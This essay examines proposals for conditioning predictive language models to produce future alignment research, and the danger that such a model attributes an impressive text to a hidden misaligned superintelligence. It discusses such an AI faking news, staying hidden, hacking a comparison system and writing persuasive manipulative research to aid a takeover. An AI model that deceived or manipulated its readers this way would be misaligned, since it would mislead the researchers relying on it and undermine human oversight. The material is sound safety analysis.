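|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 1.8% | 97.2% | 1.0% |
| 8% / 2% | 1.8% | 78.6% | 19.6% |
| 2% / 8% | 1.8% | 19.6% | 78.6% |

The AI-author explanation is equally strong in every row, but the chance of a misaligned author ranges from 1 percent to nearly 79 percent. The example probably understates that chance, because it assumes that aligned and misaligned AIs would each produce the text half the time. An aligned AI must find a full solution before it can publish one, while a misaligned AI only needs a text that convinces its readers, which should be easier.

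Hubinger and colleagues consider wording the prompt so that the imagined author is more likely to be aligned. For instance, the prompt could include a news report that all the major laboratories have agreed to build their systems by one particular method. But the prompt's writer has to know which method is safe, and anyone who knows that could build the system instead of asking a model to imagine it. The prompt helps only if it describes a world with something ours lacks, such as closer coordination between laboratories or more thorough testing.

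The prompt could also include a developer's announcement that a technique has worked, without the technical details. The announcement makes success more probable if the model is unsure whether the technique works, but it makes a mistake or manipulation more probable if the model's information strongly implies that the technique fails. Hubinger and colleagues see all this mainly as a backstop in case an attempt to predict human authors fails.

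### An author that need not exist

The model may credit the text to a misaligned AI even if no such AI ever exists and the training text contains no examples of one's work. The model only has to give such an AI some probability, and an impressive enough text will raise that probability, since such an AI could write it more easily than people could. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that we should expect models to predict malign superintelligences before anyone has built one.

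For the same reason, asking for a full solution dated today doesn't help. If one exists today, the likeliest explanation may be that a superintelligent AI also exists and nobody has noticed. A future date makes the problem worse, because powerful AI systems are more likely to exist by then, so a less surprising text is enough to make the model credit it to an AI.

The model doesn't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous. It can't reproduce exactly what a superintelligence would write, but its best guess could still be dangerous, just as a person imitating a superintelligence would give bad advice. Hubinger and colleagues think hundreds of people doing this could pose a real danger to humanity.

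For planning purposes, they go further and assume that it is always fatal to read text that a model predicts a malign superintelligence would write. This assumption is cautious and hard to believe of the models of 2022, since a model that can't invent a new alignment technique probably can't invent an irresistible deception either. But the two abilities are likely to grow together. Asking for a solution only becomes worthwhile once a model can write a correct one that persuades experts, and by then it can probably also write an incorrect one that persuades them.

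### Safe only if the future is already safe

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model can safely predict a future in which misaligned AI is unlikely to exist, but people would have been safe in that future anyway. If misaligned AI is likely, the prediction will probably contain its work. They conclude that the method does nothing to reduce the overall risk unless somebody finds a way around this problem.

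This reasoning is exact only if the model's probabilities are accurate, because its prediction depends on the probability it assigns to a misaligned AI, not the true probability. A model trained on many stories of AI takeover might predict a misaligned AI as the author in a world where nobody ever builds one. Another model might underestimate the danger and still predict human researchers in a world heading for disaster, and the work it attributes to them might be useful there.

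The argument also treats all future dates alike. Misaligned AI could be likely within twenty years but very unlikely within one. People would then be in serious danger, but a model could still safely predict the next twelve months. Lucassen relies on this difference. The risk of a manipulative prediction is currently very small, because nobody is making such predictions. The risk that researchers run out of time to solve alignment may be much larger, so it could be worth accepting some of the smaller risk to reduce the larger one.

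To decide when to ask the model, Lucassen compares the formula with *c*, which is also the chance that people achieve the result by carrying out the plan themselves. Asking the model is better when *nc* / (*nc* + 1 − *n*) > *c*, which simplifies to *n* > 1 / (2 − *c*). For a plan that is unlikely to succeed, *n* only has to be slightly above one half. With *n* = 0.99 and *c* = 0.01, the model gives a natural text about 50 percent of the time, while people would succeed 1 percent of the time.

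The comparison counts every natural text as a success and every other outcome as a total loss. But researchers who fail to solve alignment this year can usually try again next year, whereas Lucassen assumes that nobody recovers from a manipulative text. This difference matters most for a request for a full solution within a year, where *c* is tiny and most answers would be manipulative. Asking for what the field is likely to publish next year anyway gets much less from the model, but the argument mostly doesn't apply to it.

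### Would an AI always supply the text?

Lucassen's formula gives the manipulative AI a probability of 1 of producing whatever the prompt describes. Hubinger and colleagues assume much the same, on the grounds that an AI that knows which observations people will use can arrange its world to match them. A commenter under Lucassen's post was struck by how much depends on this. If the AI has to guess the prompt and does so with probability *q*, the formula becomes

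P(natural origin | text) = *nc* / (*nc* + (1 − *n*)*q*).

With *n* = 0.99, *c* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.1, the chance of a natural origin is 91 percent instead of 50. If *q* is smaller than *c*, the text is evidence against a manipulative AI. The commenter suggested keeping *q* low. The user could write ten equally useful prompts and choose one at random, or choose among a thousand weather patterns that would each push the imagined world's politics in a helpful direction.

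The reply gave an example in which at most one of four useful events can happen, and each has a one in eight chance of happening naturally. The user picks one at random. An AI that knows the list but not the choice guesses correctly one time in four, so the observation is twice as likely with the AI as without it. The user could get the same result by asking for a world in which any one of the four events happens. This has a natural probability of one half, and the AI can always arrange it, so the observation is again twice as likely with the AI. Choosing at random therefore works only as an indirect way of asking for something less specific, and the commenter accepted that the lesson is to use the least specific condition that is sufficient.

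A full solution to alignment is about the easiest request for an AI to guess. Researchers have discussed it by name in public posts since 2022, and any AI trained on the internet could find them. An AI might also write such a text without considering predictors, simply because its developers asked for one. However, a misaligned AI that is still in hiding might avoid publishing anything so conspicuous. An estimate of 1 for *q* is therefore too high, but *q* could be much lower and still far exceed the chance that humans fully solve alignment within a year.

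### Do models weigh such explanations at all?

Jermyn and a commenter on his post *Conditioning Generative Models* disagreed about how a model would explain a strange world. Jermyn had suggested predicting a world in which people outlaw simulations, perhaps because of a powerful religion that distrusts computers, and still solve alignment. The commenter was nervous about such unlikely worlds and thought a likelier explanation might be that a deceptive AI had taken over some years earlier and was putting the world through "a bunch of weird dances" to get people outside that world to simulate it.

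The commenter's worry came partly from the Solomonoff prior, a theoretical rule that gives more probability to whatever a shorter computer program can produce. Some researchers fear that scheming agents could exploit it. Jermyn replied that a language model gets its prior from a vast amount of training text and he saw no reason for it to prefer short descriptions. He then asked why an AI directing weird dances should be more likely than humans who happened to do something weird.

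If the AI would certainly stage the scene, the two explanations are equally likely when *nc* = 1 − *n*. With *n* = 0.99, this happens at *c* = 1/99, so Jermyn's explanation is more likely than the commenter's if the probability that humans would found their anti-computer religion and solve alignment is above about 1 percent, and less likely if it is below that. Neither of them had a figure for *n*, and Jermyn is right that it would have to come from the training text.

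The commenter who brought up AlphaFold also asked why an elaborate story about a careful civilization should be any safer than asking for the textbook. The story can make careful human authors more likely only if the model's predictions depend on how a text came about. If they do, an impressive prompt could also make a misaligned author more likely.

Researchers could test for this inference by taking papers on one subject, ranging from poor to better than anything people have published, and adding the words "This article was written by" to the end of each. They could then measure the probabilities a model gives to human and AI authors. If the probability of an AI author rises with quality, and not just with a machine-like style, the model is inferring AI authorship from quality, as in the chess comparison. The test would need base models, because a model trained as an assistant already answers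 as an AI character.

A different reply to the objection is that a model trained on human writing can only imitate humans. If a user asks it to play a misaligned superintelligence, it will write what a person pretending to be one would write, because it has only seen examples of that kind. If so, the prediction would be less dangerous but also less useful, since the model couldn't write research that no human could. Bad advice from a human-level imitation could still do harm.

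### How much text AI systems now write

The reply also assumes that humans wrote the training text, which is less true every year. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training. After correcting for their detection programs' errors, they estimated that a language model had written or edited text on about 24 percent of pages in August 2026. The share was close to zero before 2022 and has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. At that rate it would reach about 32 percent by August 2027, roughly the date on the imagined solution.

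The share is 11.6 percent on the few hundred sites at the center of the web's network of links, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5 percent on the least connected sites, such as those of dog walkers and roofing contractors. A prompt that names a well-known institution as its source therefore starts with a lower chance of an AI author than one that names an obscure site.

Estimates of how many research papers were written with AI help depend on what people count. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) tracks 379 words that language models overuse, such as "delves", through 1.2 million biomedical papers. It estimates that 89 percent of the papers from December 2025 had some help from a model, though a single edited paragraph can be enough for a paper to count. For random 255-word passages, the estimate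 was 68 percent in discussion sections and 32 percent in methods sections.

*More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) uses a similar method and estimates that 54 percent of astronomy papers in 2025 were written with a model's help. The estimate depends on an assumption about how often these words would appear today if language models did not exist, which nobody can observe, and other assumptions give results from 36 to about 80 percent. Authors disclosed using a model in only 0.81 percent of that year's papers, and nearly all of them said it was for grammar, clarity or other language editing.

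Programs that detect machine-written text find less of it. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) ran the commercial detector Pangram on computer science papers. The share flagged rose from 2.7 percent in 2023 to 23.3 percent in 2025, and from 7.4 to 43.3 percent among review papers. Huang and colleagues flagged 23.1 percent of prose passages and 17.6 percent of proofs in mathematics papers from August 2026. Their detector is strict about what it flags, and wrongly flagged only 0.008 percent of proofs from before ChatGPT.

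But it can confuse text that a model wrote with human text that a model polished. Huang and colleagues therefore trained another version to tell the two apart. To their surprise, it classed at most 1.1 percent of recent passages as polished in any month, and up to 31.1 percent as generated. They infer that researchers now use models for more than polishing.

A model can write a passage without having done the research in it. In their statement on AI use, Huang and colleagues report that they proposed the research questions themselves, though some ideas came up in discussions with AI. Claude models helped write the code, polished most of the main text and wrote most of the first draft of the appendix. A language model trained on this paper therefore learns from AI writing about largely human ideas.

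These figures greatly raise the prior probability that an AI wrote a given text. Suppose a model starts with a 17.6 percent chance that an AI wrote the proof in its prompt, and that an AI is ten times as likely as a human to write one that good. The chance of an AI author is then 68 percent. If the starting chance had been 0.1 percent, as it might have been a few years earlier, the same evidence would have raised it to only 1 percent.

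They are much weaker evidence about *n*, the chance that no manipulative AI is at work. A roofing contractor's chatbot-written web page, for example, is no evidence of a secret superintelligence. Most AI text in the training data probably comes from assistants that were doing roughly what somebody asked, so it should mainly teach the model to expect more text of that kind. In the three-way example, this would increase the share of harmless AI authors more than that of misaligned ones. But it also makes a human author harder to obtain, and the proposals of 2022 and 2023 relied on human authors for safety.

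## A post from 2050 or the next five years of a forum

A request for future research is surprising partly because of its date, which the prompt writer can choose freely. John Wentworth (johnswentworth online), an alignment researcher, considered asking a model for one of his own posts from 2050. Jermyn proposed asking for no more than the next five years of the Alignment Forum.

### One researcher's post from 2050

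Wentworth begins with the case for the idea, which is that a model imitating alignment researchers should do about as well as they would and can work faster. The ideal version would copy real researchers into a computer and let them work for a long time in a stable environment. People usually imagine prompting a language model for a post with Wentworth's name and a date in 2050. He thinks the two are radically different, because the copied researchers would live in a world where no AI takes over, while the post has to come from the future the model predicts.

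The post is useful only if it contains something Wentworth has not yet worked out, so the model has to extrapolate well beyond its training data. If it can't, it will return a post much like his present ones. (He allows that he may become one of those old researchers who repeat themselves for decades, in which case the prediction would be accurate but useless.) But a model that extrapolates very well may correctly predict that AI takes over the world before 2050. It would then write what a vastly superhuman AI would write while pretending to be Wentworth, presumably to help bring about that AI's own takeover. Nobody knows how wide the range is between too little extrapolation and too much.

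Wentworth measures the problem in bits, where each bit is a factor of two in probability. If the model gives humanity a 1-in-32 chance of surviving advanced AI, people need five bits of help, because 2⁵ = 32. Putting a future date in the prompt provides none of these bits, because the model still draws futures in proportion to their probability, and about 31 out of 32 will contain a takeover. Wentworth concludes that imitating humans can provide only a few bits, which is little help to people who aren't already close to solving the problem. This makes the worry that the method is safe only if the future is already safe a matter of degree.

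The user could try to rule out the takeover. Wentworth points out that a prompt only conditions the model on a text, whereas the user wants to change one fact about the world and leave the rest alone. That would require altering the model's internals, which researchers had managed only for much simpler facts. Even if the user could do this, if survival had about a one-in-a-million chance (20 bits), then in most futures without a takeover, some other unlikely event, such as a nuclear war or a large asteroid strike, would have prevented it. Almost none of these futures would have researchers working undisturbed for decades, so the user would need to specify the world in much more detail.

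Wentworth also treats the number of bits as a measure of how far the model has to extrapolate. A commenter objected that an unlikely world can be easy to predict. A prompt might list which of the next 20 days are rainy. If each day has an even chance of rain, the list has a probability of about one in a million, but it doesn't require the model to do anything difficult. The list is also little evidence of an AI, since a scheming AI makes that particular list no more likely. An improbable observation is dangerous when an AI would explain it better than chance does, and surviving against million-to-one odds is closer to that case.

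Despite these doubts, Wentworth calls this the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas". If models reached human-level intelligence next month and nobody could delay their release, he would want whoever prompts them to ask for alignment research. That person should start with research dated in the near future and read each result before asking for later dates, because it may contain a warning or a better plan.

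Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a misaligned takeover is 2 percent each year. The chance of one within *t* years is then 1 − 0.98ᵗ, or about 10 percent over five years and 43 percent over the 28 years from 2022 to 2050. Wentworth's 1-in-32 chance of survival implies a much higher risk, about 11.6 percent a year if spread evenly over the same 28 years. At that rate the chance of survival halves every 5.6 years, so a request for research from 2050 assumes survival through five halvings, or five bits, and a request for research from five years ahead assumes survival through slightly less than one.

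### The same day, many times over

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested a way to get a long stretch of work without using a distant date. The model predicts a researcher working for a short period, such as a day. It then predicts the same researcher waking up on the same date, with no memory of the earlier work but with a written record of it. A thousand repetitions give a thousand days of research, all dated today. In practice, the date would move forward with the real calendar.

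An AI takeover can spoil this only if it happens during the repeated day, which Kosoy considers a milder problem than a takeover at any time before 2050. Unlike a researcher in 2050, the real researcher is also still available, so the system can occasionally ask what they would do next and compare the answer with its prediction.

Repeating the present day helps because the model may have enough information about the present to assign almost no probability to a takeover today. That probability would be just as low in every repetition, whereas nothing in the model's training text could make it that low for a day in 2045. The repetition doesn't reduce the risk by itself. If each run had a fresh chance of a takeover, at the same 2 percent a year, 2,555 repeated days would carry the same total risk as seven ordinary years, about 13 percent.

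### Five years of the Alignment Forum

In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn assumed a model that stays accurate whatever the prompt describes. His follow-up of July 21, 2022 drops this assumption. Given a prompt in which the Industrial Revolution never happened, for instance, a real model might still predict airplanes because its training text is full of them. Jermyn therefore conditions only on what people observe after the training text ends.

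His simplest scheme is to generate a copy of the Alignment Forum as it will be in five years. The only condition the user adds is the date, and they can choose a nearer one if five years seems too risky.

The user can also direct the research by conditioning on researchers spending more time on the problems the user thinks matter most. Jermyn expects such mild conditions to do little to make a deceptive AI more likely. Lucassen's formula gives a pessimistic estimate: if the model starts with a 1 percent chance of a manipulative AI, and researchers had a one in five chance of shifting their attention this way anyway, the condition raises the chance of manipulation to about 5 percent. This assumes a manipulative AI would be certain to arrange the shift, which seems unlikely for something so ordinary.

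The third scheme is to ask the predicted researchers what they regret. Jermyn's example is an imagined 2027 note by Paul Christiano called "What I wish we had worked on 5 years ago". Even a reader who disagreed with it might learn where a line of research got stuck without spending five years on it. Lucassen also recommends hindsight, especially where researchers chose a failed approach over a better one largely by accident. Changing that choice makes the imagined world only a little less likely but could greatly improve its research.

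Hubinger and colleagues consider asking the model how to use predictive models safely. Humans are more likely to make progress on that question than to fully solve alignment, so the answer is more likely to have a human author. But the user still needs some reason to trust that the author is human. The predicted researchers might also conclude that there is no safe way, and a careful developer that had relied entirely on the method would then have wasted any lead it had.

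The value of a five-year lead depends on the deadline. In a toy example, Lucassen supposes that researchers will solve alignment in 35 years on average and that advanced AI will arrive in 25, with both times normally distributed with a standard deviation of five years. If the two dates are independent, alignment comes first only 8 percent of the time. Now suppose that research predicted from *t* years ahead saves *t* years of work, but is useless if advanced AI has already arrived in the predicted world.

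| Years ahead | Alignment solved in time | Predicted world still has no advanced AI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 100% | 8% |
| 5 | 24% | 100% | 24% |
| 10 | 50% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 18 | 87% | 92% | 80% |
| 28 | 99% | 27% | 27% |

The last column multiplies the two before it. With these dates, the best single request is for about 18 years ahead, and five years is overcautious. But this result depends on knowing when AI will arrive. If the true average is 15 years rather than 25, the chance that a world 18 years ahead has no advanced AI falls from 92 to 27 percent, while the chance at five years is still 98 percent. The table also counts a manipulative text as an ordinary failure, which favors distant dates, and assumes that the model extrapolates equally well over any distance.

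Jermyn's five years end in 2027. An accurate prediction made in 2022 would have had to include some of the machine-written text that has since spread across the web, so even five years was long enough to make it less certain that a post's author would be human.

### Putting the answer back into the prompt

Some problems need a long chain of results, each built on the one before, and five years may be too short to complete it. The obvious remedy is to run the model twice. The user takes the research that the model predicts for 2027, presents it in a new prompt as if it existed in 2022, and asks for another five years.

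Jermyn thinks that if research from the future appeared today, a powerful AI would almost certainly be involved. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with a shorter period: a year of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year. If people had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the second prompt's material overnight, and the model started with a 1 percent chance of a manipulative AI that would certainly produce it, the chance that people wrote it would be only about 1 in 10,000. Each further round would start from even less likely material. Lucassen is interested in stringing runs together to gain uninterrupted time, but lists how to do so at an acceptable risk as an open question.

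The suspicion can't grow forever, because the model will eventually correctly infer that a predictive model like itself wrote the research. Hubinger and colleagues aren't reassured, because the model may not expect such a predictor to be aligned.

Kosoy's repeated day has a similar problem. It is very strange for a researcher to wake up to a thousand days of unfamiliar notes, and the model's predictions will depend on what it thinks would explain them. We could explain truthfully in the prompt that the notes came from earlier runs, but the prompt would then describe a world where an AI is already writing the research. The scheme works best if the model has learned how this researcher responds to notes and doesn't use the notes to revise its picture of the world. Kosoy's proposal belongs to a family of methods that also train the model on the results of this repeated work. Hubinger and colleagues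 are pessimistic about using these methods with predictive models, because the training would teach the model to expect text written by an AI.

Jermyn does allow a user to use one answer to write a better question. The new prompt doesn't claim that the predicted research already exists, so it adds no suspicion. But the imagined researchers start from today's knowledge each time, so the user can give them a better direction but not five years of results.

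### Many short runs

A user who can't safely extend one run can still make many. Ten runs of five years contain 50 years of research, but no result in them builds on more than five years of earlier work. That is enough if different people could solve parts of the problem separately, but not if the hard part is a single long argument. Jermyn says nobody knows which kind of problem alignment is, and that a deep problem would require imagining a world where AI arrives later. Somebody also has to divide the problem, though Hubinger and colleagues suggest the model could predict research on how to do that.

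Each extra run adds a chance of receiving a manipulative text. If each run has an independent 1 percent risk, the chance of at least one manipulative text is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, in 100 runs and just under 10 percent in ten. Lucassen assumes that one such text is enough for disaster, so in this case ten runs are much safer than 100.

However, the risks may not be independent. The model has read far more than the user and may be almost certain whether the world contains a manipulative AI. In that case, the 1 percent mostly reflects the user's ignorance. The invented cases below all have the same risk for a single run.

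| What the user believes | Risk of one run | At least one bad run in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Every run has an independent 1% risk | 1% | 63% |
| There is a 10% chance that each run has a 10% risk, and otherwise there is none | 1% | 10% |
| There is a 1% chance that every run is bad, and otherwise none is | 1% | 1% |

In the bottom row, a hundred runs are no more dangerous than one. Lucassen warns that a manipulative AI could undo this protection by hiding. If the AI leaves no trace on the internet, the model can't determine whether the AI exists, so some samples will include it and others won't. The average risk is the same, but the user's situation is now closer to the top row.

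Jermyn suggested in *Conditioning Generative Models* that users check several versions of a predicted text against each other, and Hubinger and colleagues consider taking a majority vote across runs. A vote can help if bad runs are rare and independent, and if processing one does no harm. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that last condition, because a predicted AI might try to hack the computer doing the comparison. If the risks are fully correlated, a vote doesn't help, because the runs would all be bad at once and could all agree.

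### An easy step and a hard step

Researchers could make the request less surprising by doing part of the work themselves and asking the model only for the rest. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* tests this with a plan in which people would complete an easy step with probability *a* = 0.9 and a hard one with probability *b* = 0.1. The model's prior probability of a world without manipulative AI is again *n*, set here to 0.99.

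| Approach | Chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for both steps in one request | *nab* / (*nab* + 1 − *n*) | 89.9% |
| Ask for each step in a separate request | [*na* / (*na* + 1 − *n*)] × [*nb* / (*nb* + 1 − *n*)] | 89.8% |
| Do the easy step, ask for the hard one | *a* × *nb* / (*nb* + 1 − *n*) | 81.7% |
| Ask for the easy step, do the hard one | *b* × *na* / (*na* + 1 − *n*) | 9.9% |
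| Do both steps | *ab* | 9.0% |

Doing the easy step ourselves is a mistake. It makes the request less surprising, which lowers the risk of a manipulative text from 10.1 to 9.2 percent, but people fail at the easy step 10 percent of the time, which far outweighs that gain. Lucassen finds that a single request for the whole plan is always better than splitting the steps between people and the model, if the steps are independent.

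Whether to make one request or two depends on how hard the steps are. Two separate requests do better if *a* + *b* is less than 2 − 1/*n*, which is about 0.99 here. In the example the sum is 1, so a single request does slightly better. If both steps had a 10 percent chance, one request would succeed 50 percent of the time and two would succeed 82 percent of the time, because asking for two unlikely things together is much more suspicious than asking for each alone. The calculation for two requests assumes that their risks are independent. If the risks were fully correlated, two requests would succeed 90.8 percent of the time in the original example, slightly more often than one.

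For this plan, people should do everything themselves only if *n* is below about 0.52. Above that, using the model is more likely to succeed, but whenever the single request fails, the result is a manipulative text.

The plan's steps must also produce something that can be written down. Lucassen notes that a predicted world can supply a proof or an instruction manual, but not a treaty its governments signed or the skill its researchers acquired. If the hard step is getting rival laboratories to cooperate, a perfect account of how the predicted laboratories did it still leaves most of the work to be done.

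### Asking for no more than the model can write

Lucassen calculates that some texts are too unlikely to be worth requesting. The limit is the odds that a manipulative AI exists, multiplied by the odds of success by the best other method. If the odds of a manipulative AI are 1 to 99 and people have a 9 percent chance of carrying out the plan themselves, nobody should ask for anything less likely than about one in a thousand. The limit rises as people's own chance improves, and at 50 percent it would be about one in a hundred. Lucassen adds that a sensible user would stop long before the limit, because at that point even a text that guaranteed success would only break even.

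The limit doesn't measure what the model is able to write. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "capability elicitation frontier" for the level at which a request calls for the best work a model can do. A request below that level wastes some of the model's ability, and a request above it often gets the model's best work but adds needless risk.

As models improve, the method for drawing out their abilities has to change. Developers can safely ask a weak model for anything because it has no dangerous abilities. Hubinger and colleagues hope that once models outperform a typical person, careful prompts will still work for anything a conceivable group of humans could produce. No prompt can make a human author plausible for work beyond that level, so developers would need a different method.

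Hubinger and colleagues' test can locate the frontier with a series of less and less likely prompts. Suppose four prompts describe results that people would produce with probabilities of 50, 10, 1 and 0.1 percent, and the answers score 50, 64, 65 and 65 out of 100. With *n* = 0.99, the chances that the author is manipulative are 2, 9, 50 and 91 percent. Moving from the second prompt to the third adds one point to the score but raises the risk from 9 to 50 percent, so the user should go back to the second.

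The problem with the test is that it finds the frontier only by going past it. Smaller steps between prompts would help, as would Wentworth's rule of reading each answer before asking for more. Scores based on readers' opinions are also hard to trust, because a manipulative author would write what readers rate highly, and the answers might seem to keep improving. A developer could avoid this by using problems with checkable answers to find roughly how ambitious a request can be before it stops helping. The result would still have to carry over to alignment research, where few answers are easy to check.

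## A textbook from a world without advanced AI

Research dated a few years ahead is safer to request than research dated 2050, mainly because people have less time to build a dangerous AI before the research is written. Describing a world in which nobody builds one also lowers the risk. The imagined researchers could then work for decades or centuries, and the model would predict what they eventually write.

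### Two thousand years of alignment research

*Conditioning Generative Models* contains the most ambitious prompt of this kind. It describes a world where humanity agrees in the year 2000 to ban research that makes machine learning more capable. Chips with more than 10,000 transistors become controlled substances, which would rule out the processor of every personal computer sold that year. Software that performs optimization gets the same strict oversight as airplane software, and computers run only programs that someone has reviewed and signed. Humanity also spends 2 percent of its GDP on the alignment problem for 2,000 years, which adds up to 40 years of the world's entire output.

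These arrangements stay in place until the year 4000. People sometimes break the ban, but nobody builds a system with human-level ability in any area covered by a set benchmark. Then researchers claim to have solved alignment and produce a textbook with proofs that its methods work. People spend another century building proof checkers under strict supervision and using them to check the book. Independent researchers also confirm that it is correct as far as they can tell. The prompt ends with "The contents of the textbook are:".

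Jermyn acknowledges that this world is improbable. He attributes this more to the amount of detail in its description than to the difficulty of alignment, because nobody knows how to describe a probable world in much detail. He also notes that 2,000 years might not be enough, in which case the most likely world that fits the prompt could be one where the researchers are confused or somebody has built an advanced AI. To catch this, he would generate several textbooks from slightly different histories, compare them, and run their proofs through checkers built in our world.

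Hubinger and colleagues are less confident about proofs. We don't know how to formally verify most of what we want from a powerful AI, and they expect any checking system to have weaknesses, especially if a person reads the output. A checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its premises, but somebody still has to judge whether the theorem's definition of "aligned" is right.

Most lines of the prompt also state facts, but a prompt can establish only observations. A commenter asked Jermyn whether the prompt describes the world or merely what people in it believe. He replied that a user can condition on anything somebody could record, such as a picture from a camera ten kilometers above New York or newspapers reporting that a laboratory has solved alignment, but not on the laboratory having solved it. Jermyn agreed with the commenter that the same newspapers would exist if the laboratory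 had made a mistake, perhaps because an early deceptive AI had misled it. The line about violations therefore has to be weakened to say that inspectors never found a human-level system, which would still be true if an AI were well hidden.

The long period of stability is also unlikely. If the arrangements had a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, they would last 2,000 years with probability 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 540 million. A hidden AI that ran the world could keep them in place indefinitely. If the model initially assigns such an AI a 1 percent probability, the AI becomes the more likely explanation unless the risk of collapse is below about 0.23 percent a year, which means an average lifetime of more than 430 years.

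The early starting date helps because a hidden superintelligence was much less likely in 2000 than now. But the model's training text covers the years since 2000, and no such ban appears in it, so Jermyn's July 2022 follow-up avoids changing the past.

### Milder ways to delay AI

The mildest event in the follow-up is a US ban on exporting designs for machine-learning chips. Most of these chips are designed in the US but made abroad, so a ban would hold back production, but only for the few years manufacturers needed to build new plants in the US. Jermyn thinks such a ban is quite plausible because the US has a long history of misguided protectionism and chips are easy to call a national security issue.

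To gain more, Jermyn suggests turning civilization away from AI. For instance, a religion might arise that finds dignity only in the products of human work, and people might put their efforts into exploring space. A hidden AI could also cause such a large change in values, so he wants something like the chip ban to come first and make advanced AI extremely unlikely while the religion spreads. The user would then move forward perhaps a month at a time, adding very mild conditions and looking for a likely, entirely human path away from AI.

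"First" must mean earlier in the imagined timeline, because the order in which a user supplies the same observations makes no difference to a predictor that handles probabilities correctly. Even in small steps, a user who always continues from the better half of the model's predictions for the next month will have chosen a path with a probability of 1 in 4,096 after a year. An AI that wanted to be chosen could supply the better half every time.

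Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the prompt could report bad news, such as a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a diplomatic crisis that damages supply chains, a steep rise in the price of computing, a catastrophic solar flare, or an AI winter, a period when interest and funding dry up. The event need not be desirable, but it must slow AI down substantially, and the model must not consider it too unlikely. The most extreme suggestion is an all-out nuclear war that sets civilization back but leaves enough alignment researchers alive to continue their work for a long time. Hubinger and colleagues consider nuclear war "not that unlikely", and it requires far less cooperation than a worldwide ban on chips.

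The relevant probability, however, is that of both the war and the research happening. Survivors short of food and electricity would have much less time for alignment than Jermyn's well-funded researchers. They would also have to leave the kind of record that the model has learned to predict. A war severe enough to stop AI research might leave the world without an internet, and Lucassen lists as an open question whether a user can condition on such a world.

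All these events affect the risk in two ways. They make it less likely that somebody builds a misaligned AI during the imagined years, but they make it more likely that one existed from the start and arranged or faked the event. Let *a* be the probability the model gives to a misaligned AI already existing, *c* the probability of the event in a world without one, and *r* the chance that such an AI appears later even though the event has happened. If an existing AI would always produce the event, then

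P(misaligned AI behind the text) = [*a* + (1 − *a*)*cr*] / [*a* + (1 − *a*)*c*].

The table uses invented values for a prompt requesting research from 20 years in the future. Without any special event, the risk of a misaligned AI is 2 percent a year. The export ban postpones this risk by five years, and the loss of the factories by ten.

| Event in the prompt | *c* | *r* | Risk if *a* = 0.1% | Risk if *a* = 1% |
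|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| US bans export of chip designs | 20% | 26% | 27% | 30% |
| Disaster destroys chip factories | 10% | 18% | 19% | 26% |
| Nuclear war, researchers survive | 1% | 1% | 10% | 51% |
| Lasting worldwide ban on advanced chips | 1 in a million | 0% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

If the model assigns a 0.1 percent chance to an advanced AI already existing, the nuclear war is the best choice in the table. At 1 percent, the loss of the factories is best, and the war is worse than adding nothing.

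### How unlikely a safe condition can be

Even if an event rules out all later AI, the risk can't fall below *a*. Once *c* falls below about *a*, an existing AI becomes the most likely explanation for the event. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the model's belief in an existing superintelligent AI sets a floor on the risk. They think this belief could be quite strong by the time anyone has a predictor powerful enough to be worth asking, if only because the model would be uncertain about what other AI laboratories were doing.

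The AI could match a report of a war by producing a few false news stories, which is much easier than starting a war. If the AI would produce the required observations only some of the time, the floor falls in proportion.

The risk depends on the probability the model assigns to the event, which may be very different from the user's estimate. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model with an advanced understanding of international politics that rates a major nuclear war as extremely unlikely. Suppose the user puts the chance of war at 1 in 100 and the model puts it at 1 in 10,000, while both put the chance that a misaligned AI already exists at 1 in 1,000. The user would then expect a 9 percent risk of getting a manipulative text, when the real risk is 91 percent.

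For future events, the user can avoid this mistake by first finding out what probabilities the model assigns to those events. This is much harder for an imagined version of the present. It may also be hard to find out what probability the model assigns to a hidden AI, and Lucassen leaves open whether anyone could test this safely.

There is a second floor because the model may give some probability to its training text coming from a simulation, perhaps one that a future AI runs to influence the model's predictions. Anything in a prompt could also happen in a simulation, so no choice of events can rule this out. Moving the imagined events into the past lowers the first floor but not the second. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a model that has learned to predict the output of one specific, physical process of data collection and gives no probability to other sources. They think we would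 probably need tools for inspecting a model's internals to be confident that it works this way.

### Predicting a plan or carrying it out

People could try to carry out some of these plans themselves. A government could restrict chip exports, for example, and hope that researchers used the extra years well. By the comparison in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, predicting a plan is better than carrying it out when *n* > 1 / (2 − *c*). Here *n* is again the model's prior probability of a world without a manipulative AI, and *c* is people's own chance of success. Rearranged, the rule sets a limit on *c*:

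*c* < 2 − 1/*n*.

With *n* = 0.99, people should have the model predict any plan they have less than a 99 percent chance of carrying out successfully. With *n* = 0.75, the limit is 67 percent, and with *n* = 0.6 it is 33 percent. The limit is zero at *n* = 0.5, so prediction is never better at or below that value.

If a plan is very unlikely to succeed, prediction multiplies its chance of success by about *n*/(1 − *n*), the odds against a manipulative AI. These odds are 99 to 1 when *n* is 0.99 but only 1 to 1 when *n* is 0.5, in which case prediction doesn't improve the plan's chance of success.

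Lucassen makes strong assumptions for this result. The model predicts as well as the user needs, and its only objective is to predict each text accurately. Its predictions ignore the possibility that it is in a simulation and the possibility that anyone in the predicted world will read the output of its copies there. Lucassen also assumes that our own world contains no manipulative AI, since otherwise we would already have lost. As before, if the predicted world contains a manipulative AI, that AI always supplies the text, and the text is always fatal. Any natural text counts as a success.

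On these assumptions, Lucassen judged in 2022 that prediction was probably the better option, unless somebody found a really good plan or developers had to include training text so recent that *n* dropped below one half.

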